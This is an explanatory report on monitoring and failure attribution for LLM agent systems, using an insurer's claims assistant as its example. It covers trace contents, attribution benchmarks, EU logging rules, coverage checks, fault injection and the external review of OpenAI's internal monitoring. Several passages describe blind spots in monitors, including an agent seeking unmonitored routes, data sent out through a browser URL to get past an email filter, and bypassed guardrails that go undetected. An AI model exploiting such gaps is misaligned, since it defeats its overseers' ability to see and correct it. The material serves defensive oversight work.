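The inputs show that the error came from the template that builds the search query. It used May 1, 2025, the day the customer signed her contract, instead of the treatment date, and the search returned the right clause for the date it was given. The version numbers show that the error began with version 12 of the template, since claims under version 11 used the treatment date.

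After repairing the template, the engineer can search the stored traces for other claims that used version 12 and an outdated limit. Most of those customers probably never complained. Nobody had read their traces before, but the insurer needs those traces to find out whom it underpaid.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

An insurer that installs a standard tracing tool may find the last column of the table missing. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define which fields a tool should record and what to call them. According to the vendor OpenObserve, the core fields are the type of operation, the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, and the number of input and output tokens. Recording the text of prompts and responses is opt-in because it often contains personal data.

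An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* stated that fields with user input or model output "SHOULD NOT be captured by default". TrueFoundry, another vendor, writes that in the current version the event carrying this content is still opt-in, and that some programming languages don't support it yet. For the physiotherapy claim, a default trace might therefore show which model answered, how long it took and how many tokens it read, but it wouldn't show the €800 clause or the date in the query.

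According to OpenTelemetry, if the insurer opts in, a field called gen_ai.input.messages holds the chat history the model received. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced separate events for each message with three combined fields for instructions, inputs and outputs. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still has the status "Development", existing tools should keep their old format unless the user chooses the new one, so two components of the same pipeline may record the same information under different names. The insurer should open a few finished traces after each upgrade and check that the inputs are there.

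In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how much the missing content matters. They generated 216 artificial runs with a fault and 96 without. In each faulty run, one step chose a reference that was valid but wrong for the task, such as an outdated version. Later steps followed the reference correctly and updated the wrong record, and a final check detected the mismatch. The wrong date in the insurer's query is a similar fault.

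Five language models then had to detect whether a run contained a fault and identify the step where it started. With the complete trace, they identified the right step in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions, they identified it in at most 0.5% of cases, though they still detected faults almost perfectly. Their F1 score for detection, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were correct, was at least 99.5%.

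This result is partly due to the design, because the reduced traces omitted the reference that the faulty step had chosen. An operator could keep that reference by recording content or adding custom fields. The benchmark also contains only one family of artificial faults. Still, it shows that a trace can be good enough for detecting a failure but almost useless for finding its cause.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of traces that looked identical although the fault had started in different places. The correct answer was that a single origin couldn't be determined from the evidence. When the models were told to check for sufficient evidence first, the rate of unsupported answers fell by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of them. The other two named a single origin every time. Before relying on a model to investigate failures, an insurer should remove fields from a few traces and check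 whether the model answers that the origin can't be determined.

### TraceElephant: 220 failed runs

Real failures are messier than these artificial ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the runs. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, produced 44. The first two worked on questions that require web research and other tools.

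The researchers placed a small program between each system and its language model to record every request and response. Each trace contains every step's inputs, outputs and any available tool logs, along with the agents' configuration and the system's design and code.

Three people with at least a year's experience building such systems labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They first worked independently, then discussed every run that any of them had marked as uncertain, and then checked samples of one another's labels. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even with the full trace, they sometimes disagreed about where a failure began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels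 as costly and often ambiguous.

The cause of a failure is ambiguous partly because benchmarks define it differently. In TraceElephant, the decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If intake misreads an invoice and a later validation step misses the error, the decisive step is validation, because the system could have recovered until then. In Who&When, an older benchmark, it is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that step is intake, though the insurer would want to repair both.

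The main tests used GPT-4o as the investigator. In the static agentic method, the model could list the outputs of all steps, open the full record of any step, and submit an answer when ready. It also received the correct solution to the task or, for software repairs, the test results. The table shows how often it was right and includes results for a variant that re-ran part of the system.

| Evidence available | Decisive step | Responsible agent |
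|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 17% | 54% |
| Everything except inputs | 19% | 56% |
| Everything except configuration and design | 23% | 57% |
| Full trace | 30% | 66% |
| Full trace and re-running | 33% | 67% |

Full traces raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused a failure by 13 percentage points, or 76% in relative terms. Inputs made the largest difference, since removing them alone lowered accuracy by 11 points. Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, which records agents' outputs without the inputs behind them. They concluded that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures, or about 39, from such records. Even a better investigator couldn't do so, because the records lack the necessary evidence.

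But even with the full trace, the method found the decisive step in only 30% of runs. Without the correct solution it did worse, finding the step in 26% of runs and the responsible agent in 59%. The insurer is closer to this second case when a monitor flags a letter and nobody yet knows what the letter should have said.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The method named the right step in 52% of runs where the decisive step came in the last third, but in only 8% where it came in the first third. An early planning error may look reasonable until it makes later steps fail. The same is true of upstream faults, so a method's average accuracy may overstate how well it finds them.

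Re-running the system tests a suspicion directly. The investigator proposes up to three candidate steps. For each one, the system runs again up to that step, and the investigator changes the step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, then watches the next three steps. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for this kind of test in its title. In TraceElephant, re-running added three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 runs. The gain may be small because three steps can show only a local improvement, and because a language model may take a different path on each run. An insurer would have to send any payments in a re-run to a test account and restore the versions named in the trace.

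### Newer methods and models

GPT-4o was already an old model when TraceElephant appeared, and researchers have since tried newer models and specialised methods. Most report results on Who&When, which has a set of short runs averaging nine steps and a set of long runs averaging 29.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) trained a small network to score each step from a numerical representation of its text. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) took a similar approach but used the internal states of a larger language model as it reads the trace. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) simply asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the step that caused the failure.

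| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly (tested by Zhu and colleagues) | 12–20% | 3–7% |
| StepFinder | 30% | 23% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |
| Five recent models, asked directly | 43–52% | 25–39% |

Better models have clearly helped, but they still miss many decisive steps. Working from outputs alone, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the decisive step in 52% of short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39% of long ones. These results don't show how much the same models would gain from full inputs.

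The rows can't be ranked fairly because the test sets differ. StepFinder's results cover all 184 runs and ReCast's cover 182. Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes the score on long runs by 3.6 points. The set-up also affects the scores. When Jin and colleagues tested StepFinder, it scored 23% on short runs instead of 30%.

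On TraceElephant, ReCast found the step that caused the failure in 36% of Captain-Agent runs and 27% of Magentic-One runs. The static agentic method with GPT-4o had scored 31% on both when given the correct solution, and 25% and 26% respectively without it. ReCast's test left out SWE-Agent. The two papers also report different results for simple prompting. When models received a whole Captain-Agent trace at once, they named the right step in 7% to 15% of runs in Jin and colleagues' tests and 22% to 29% in Chen and colleagues', although Jin and colleagues used newer models. When models read the same traces step by step, Jin and colleagues got the higher scores, 24% to 29% against 18% to 22%. A gap of a few points between the two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

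ReCast's highest score, 91%, comes from the Who&When Pro benchmark. The benchmark consists of runs that originally succeeded but failed after one error was inserted, so the cause of each failure is certain. But the runs average only six steps, a random guess is right 26% of the time, and ReCast had trained on 5,006 runs from the same benchmark. An insurer shouldn't expect the same accuracy on its own failures.

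A shortlist may be more useful than a single answer. ReCast put the labelled step among its top five in 78% of Captain-Agent runs, and the traces in its TraceElephant test had 25 candidate steps on average. StepFinder put it among the top three in up to 65% of short runs and 35% of long ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a small model to pick out suspicious steps, so a language model needs to judge only those and their immediate context. The insurer would still store the whole trace, because it can't know in advance which steps will be shortlisted.

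ReCast and similar tools read the internal states of a separate model as it processes the trace, so they don't need access to those of the model that failed. An insurer that rents its assistant could therefore run an open-weight investigator on its own computers. Zheng and colleagues found that even small models hold more information than their answers reveal. When asked, seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 24% of short runs, while classifiers trained on their activations identified it in 37% to 48%.

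The insurer can also combine investigations of similar failures. Suppose the faulty query template causes 40 complaints, and the investigator names the template in 12 of them (30%). If its 28 wrong answers are scattered across many steps, the template will be the most common answer. But if the investigator names the search component in all 28, because the first visible error appears there, the most common answer will lead to the wrong repair. An engineer should therefore read at least a few of the traces in full before changing anything.

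### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by both the provider that supplies it and the deployer that uses it. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

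These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation of July 8, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by the end of July.

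The claims assistant may not be a high-risk system. The 2024 list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention claims handling. If the insurer uses past claim amounts in an AI system that sets health premiums, that system would probably fall under the rules, and 30 days would be too soon to delete its logs.

Article 12 also doesn't require operators to store the full input of every step. A log of times, model versions and decisions might satisfy it without showing whether the search failed or received the wrong date.

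## Testing whether the claimed coverage is real

A log can satisfy the law and still be missing runs, and an engineer who reads only the log can't tell. A monitor's dashboard has the same weakness if it calculates coverage by dividing the runs the monitor checked by the runs it received. Such a dashboard can still show 100% when part of the system never sends the monitor anything. To check its actual coverage, the insurer needs evidence from outside the log and the dashboard.

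### Counting traffic from an independent source

The insurer rents its language model from a provider that bills for every call, so the insurer can compare the bill with the number of calls the monitor recorded. Suppose one day's bill covers 330,000 calls, with 300,000 from the claims assistant and 30,000 from an overnight job that re-examines old claims. Another team built the job, and nobody connected it to the monitor. Half of the job's calls went to the provider's most powerful model, which the assistant uses only for large claims.

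| Calls included in the total | Total | Monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the monitor received | 299,700 | 299,700 | 100% |
| Calls from the claims assistant | 300,000 | 299,700 | 99.9% |
| All calls on the bill | 330,000 | 299,700 | 90.8% |
| Calls to the most powerful model | 60,000 | 45,000 | 75% |

All four percentages are correct, and they describe the same monitor on the same day.

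Two published figures for OpenAI need the same care. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but this figure covers only coding agents and comes from the company itself. According to the news outlet CNA, METR estimated in October that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable was eligible for monitoring.

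The October total includes agents that do other work but leaves out weaker models. It also counts traffic eligible for monitoring, and a monitor may not have read all of it. The dates differ too. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators assessed the system as it stood on and before July 21. In March, OpenAI still counted GPT-5.4 Thinking among its most powerful models, so the two totals probably have few models in common. Both figures could be right, and the gap between them doesn't show that coverage fell.

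Matching totals can also hide gaps. If the monitor loses 100 runs and records another 100 twice, its count still matches the bill. The insurer should therefore match individual runs by their identifiers. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, used a similar check when they collected logs from five open-source systems that answer questions from documents. After each session, they checked that every question had exactly one run, with an answer and a record of every expected stage, and they repeated any session that failed.

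Their work also shows what a gateway can miss. They routed each system's outgoing calls through a proxy, a relay program that records whatever passes through it. Two of the five systems searched their documents inside their own process, so they made no outgoing calls for the proxy to record. A third used a protocol that the proxy couldn't forward, so they had to add a separate logger for it.

Recording network traffic in the operating system catches calls that bypass a proxy, but it also has gaps. The tools used in *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (2026) could convert records for common web and database protocols, but had no specialised decoder for Thrift, a binary protocol. For payments, the bank's statement is a better source for the insurer because it lists every transfer, whatever software triggered it.

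These comparisons should be made separately for each way of using the system. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that three of the coding tool's surfaces have their telemetry configured elsewhere, and that a form under "Monitoring" in the administrator's console applies to only one product, Cowork. An administrator who fills in that form could easily believe it covers everything.

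A list of checks doesn't show how many of an agent's possible actions are monitored. *The Two Boundaries* gives the example of an agent with tools for email, database queries and web browsing. A filter checks its emails for sensitive data, but the agent can put the same data into a web address and send it out through the browser. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, which this agent has no way to obtain, so that check makes the list longer without covering anything the agent can do. The insurer should start from the assistant's tools and permissions and mark which of them a monitor observes.

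### How small gaps add up

If a monitor observes 99% of actions and its misses are independent, a run of 300 actions has a 95% chance of including at least one it doesn't observe. The claims assistant takes 30 steps per claim, so each claim has a 26% chance of at least one step missing from the record. That would affect about 2,600 of the day's 10,000 claims.

The gaps are not independent when they share a cause, such as an unmonitored tool, a misconfigured server or an hour when the monitor was down. They are also not independent if an agent looks for unmonitored routes. In either case, the insurer's 3,000 unobserved steps a day could all belong to the same 100 claims.

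The second pattern, in which the monitor misses whole claims, is usually more dangerous, even though the 95% figure sounds worse. Suppose a fraud takes five steps, and the monitor would recognise it from any one of them. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going unobserved, the chance of missing all five is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the monitor instead misses 1% of claims entirely, the chance is one in 100. For a harmful act that takes a single step, the chance is one in 100 under either pattern.

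The insurer can find out which pattern it has by counting the missing steps in each claim. If about a quarter of claims have a gap, the gaps are close to independent. If closer to 1% do, the gaps have a common cause that an engineer can look for.

### Planting known faults

A monitor can receive all the traffic and still miss faults in it. The insurer can measure this by submitting fictitious claims, with payments going to a test account, and planting a harmless fault at each stage. It might add a zero to an invoice total at intake, put an expired clause among the search results, insert an invented exclusion into the model's reply, duplicate a payment instruction and change the amount in a letter.

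For each fault, the insurer records which monitors flagged it, how long they took and when a person responded. It should insert some of the faults on a Friday evening, because a monitor may flag a fault within seconds but the alert may still wait until Monday. It also needs fictitious claims without faults, to see how often the monitors flag those.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ran such a test on five multi-agent systems, including one that writes database queries and one that evaluates job candidates. They planted ten types of fault, with 25 runs of each, and added 25 clean runs. They removed every sign of the planting from the records, then gave the records to five language models acting as monitors. Each monitor ranked the most likely explanations from a list of the ten faults and "no fault". The table shows how often two of the monitors ranked the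 right fault in their top three, for seven of the ten types.

| Planted fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| A request to another agent times out | 20 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| A tool responds about 15 seconds late | 9 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 3 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| A tool's response contains altered data | 5 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
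| An oversized response enters the model's context | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| A guardrail passes a request it should block | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The monitors averaged 35% and 34% over all ten faults, but these averages are almost no guide to how they handle any particular fault. They did well when the fault left an error message. A bypassed guardrail leaves the same "pass" record as a legitimate approval, and the monitors usually concluded that nothing was wrong. Giving Qwen3-14B a clean run of the same task for comparison raised its score on oversized responses by 55 percentage points. It didn't help with the bypassed guardrail, because the clean run had also recorded a pass.

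Naming the right fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these scores probably understate how often the monitors would have noticed a problem. The researchers also didn't test simple rules. A timer on each tool call, for example, might have caught many of the delays.

Qwen3-14B recognised 24 of the 25 clean runs as clean and DeepSeek-v4-pro recognised 22. With so few runs, Qwen3-14B's one false alarm is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 20%, or about 10 to 2,000 false alarms a day on 10,000 daily claims. The insurer will get a much better estimate from flags its staff have already reviewed on ordinary traffic.

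A planted fault may also have no effect. Naveed and colleagues altered one stage at a time in their five running systems, for instance by misspelling a name in a search query or removing the passage that held the answer. Their judges confirmed a fault at the intended stage in only 345 of 634 such runs. In many of the others, a later step made up for the change. If 54 of the insurer's 100 planted faults take effect and the monitor flags 49 of those, its detection rate is 91%, not 49%. The insurer should therefore check that each planted fault took effect at its own stage before scoring the monitor.

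The insurer can also calculate its own masking rate by comparing the faults that took effect with the final letters. In 1,500 runs without planted faults, Naveed and colleagues found a faulty stage in 551, of which 202 still ended in a correct answer, a masking rate of 37%, although the judges were language models and needed a third model to settle about a quarter of the 1,500 cases.

The choice of faults can make a monitor look better than it is. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents and examined 8,335 failed tasks with complete detection records. Of these failures, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share was 76.2% when the fault had removed part of a message and left the rest readable. An insurer that tests only with outages and crashes would miss this kind of failure.

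Labelling the planted faults can also spoil the test. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each planted fault in the trace, which helps an engineer follow its effects. A monitor that reads the same trace could detect the mark instead of the fault, so the insurer should keep its list of planted faults outside the trace.

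Even a careful test may overstate the monitor's performance. Naveed and colleagues' detector had an F1 score of 0.84 when tested on planted faults and 0.73 on natural ones. The coding agent Codex fell from 0.82 to 0.52. Part of the drop occurs because F1 tends to be higher when faults are common, and 69% of runs in the first set contained a fault, compared with 37% in the second. But Codex also missed more than half of the naturally faulty stages. The insurer should treat its results on planted faults as a best case.

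### Estimating what every monitor missed

Planted faults cover only failures someone has thought of. To estimate how many real failures got past all the monitors, the insurer can compare what two of them caught. Suppose that over a month, staff confirm 40 real failures flagged by the output check and 50 flagged by a full-trace review, with 20 of them flagged by both.

The review caught 20 of the output check's 40 failures, or half. If it catches half of all failures, its 50 are half of the total:

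total failures ≈ 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

Together, the monitors found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 of an estimated 100, so they missed about 30. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 76 to 121, and the number missed from about 6 to 51.

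Staff have to confirm the flags first, because two monitors rarely raise the same false alarm. If each list also contained 20 false alarms, with none in common, the formula would give 60 × 70 ÷ 20 = 210.

More seriously, the formula is reliable only if the monitors miss failures independently. Suppose there are 100 failures and each monitor catches 50. If their misses are independent, both catch 25 of the same failures and the estimate is correct. If the same failures are easy for both to catch, the overlap might be 40, and the estimate falls to 50 × 50 ÷ 40, or about 63. The monitors found 60 failures in total, so the insurer would conclude that they had missed two or three when they had missed 40.

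An estimate based on two monitors leaves out failures that neither can detect. Zhang and colleagues tested five monitors, and none named the bypassed guardrail in more than one of 25 runs, so an estimate from any two of them would leave out nearly all bypassed guardrails.

In an extreme example, OpenAI stated that its monitor had flagged every case its employees reported. The overlap is then the employees' whole list, so the formula gives an estimate of zero missed failures, even if there were many that neither the monitor nor the employees noticed.

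The estimate can also be too high if the monitors specialise, because one that looks mainly for payment errors and another that looks mainly for invented clauses will flag few of the same cases. The insurer should pick two monitors that look for the same failures in different evidence, such as the output check and customers' complaints, and treat the result as a likely minimum. A random audit of unflagged claims doesn't depend on overlap between monitors, but it also finds only the failures that auditors can recognise.

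### Monitoring the monitors

Monitoring can fail, sometimes from the first day. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) examined three prototypes, one of which sorts incoming emails and requests, drafts replies and carries out approved actions. That prototype's developers had written and tested the code that labels trace records in a standard format, and their plan named three systems for handling the records. But nobody had configured the exporter, the component that sends the records, so none ever reached any of those systems.

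The tests had passed because they checked the labelling but not the delivery. The same prototype included an agent framework that it set up but never ran. The researchers found this by checking which packages the program loaded while handling a live request. Only evidence from a running system can settle such questions, because tracing software can stay installed after someone turns recording off.

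Monitoring can fail unnoticed because the rest of the system keeps running, often by design. The logging software described in *AgentTrace* (2026) never lets a failure in recording or export stop the agent. The insurer would want the same, since a log server outage shouldn't delay payouts to customers. But Grynets and colleagues warn that degraded monitoring can conceal new quality or security problems.

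The insurer can guard against this with the fictitious claims it already sends through the system every ten minutes. A separate program checks that each claim's trace has arrived and alerts an engineer if two in a row are missing. That program has to run outside the monitoring system and send its alerts by another route, or the same outage could disable both the monitoring and the alerts.

It should also check what each trace contains. In the email prototype, the format for incoming messages dropped unrecognised fields, including attachments, without reporting an error. In the claims assistant, the same fault would discard the attached invoice.

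Unlike a logging failure, the failure of a check that blocks harmful actions should stop the action. For example, if the payment rules are unavailable, the assistant should hold the payment. The email prototype's authorisation step blocked the action in every outage the researchers simulated. It didn't store these blocks as final decisions, so a retry after the outage got a proper review.

### When to repeat the tests

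| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, permission or way of starting the assistant | The new actions bypass the monitors | The traffic count, and planted faults on the new route |
| A new model or prompt, for the assistant or a monitor | Failures take a different form, or a monitor stops recognising them | Planted faults at every stage, and clean claims |
| An upgrade of shared software or the trace format | Records stop arriving or lose fields | The check for complete traces |
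| A new policy or type of claim | The monitors apply outdated rules | Planted faults in the new claims |
| A new rota or alert system | Alerts reach nobody | A planted fault, followed until a person responds |

New tools are easy to overlook because, as *The Two Boundaries* argues, different teams decide, on different timetables, what a system can do and what its oversight covers. The paper has no measurements to support this, but the insurer's overnight job would be a typical case.

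Grynets and colleagues have direct evidence on the effect of changing models. On a small model, their email prototype misclassified one out-of-scope message in every repeat. On a larger model, with nothing else changed, it classified that message correctly all five times. A rewritten prompt that improved results on the smallest model worsened them on a mid-sized one. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for its replacement.

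They also found two packages that conflicted only when they ran in the same process. The conflict first showed up when a different component began failing tests it had previously passed. After an upgrade, the insurer should test the whole pipeline, including the parts that nobody changed. It should also repeat the tests on a fixed schedule, because an outside provider may change a model or a server without telling its customers.

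### What an outside assessor should ask to see

An assessor should begin with the raw counts behind any coverage figure and check where the total came from, which period it covers and which traffic the company left out. The company should also provide the full list of faults it planted, including those its monitors missed and those that never took effect. It should also provide its false alarms and the confirmed failures that each monitor caught.

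Documents can describe a system that was never fully built, so the assessor should also choose which evidence to examine. The assessor can pick 20 calls from the provider's bill and ask for their traces, or have an engineer disconnect the monitor from a test system and time how long it takes someone to notice.

This requires more access than companies usually give outsiders. For the pilot behind METR's estimate, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redacted material. An assessor working for the insurer's customers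 or regulator should secure agreement beforehand that the published version will include the totals behind each percentage and the planted faults that went undetected.
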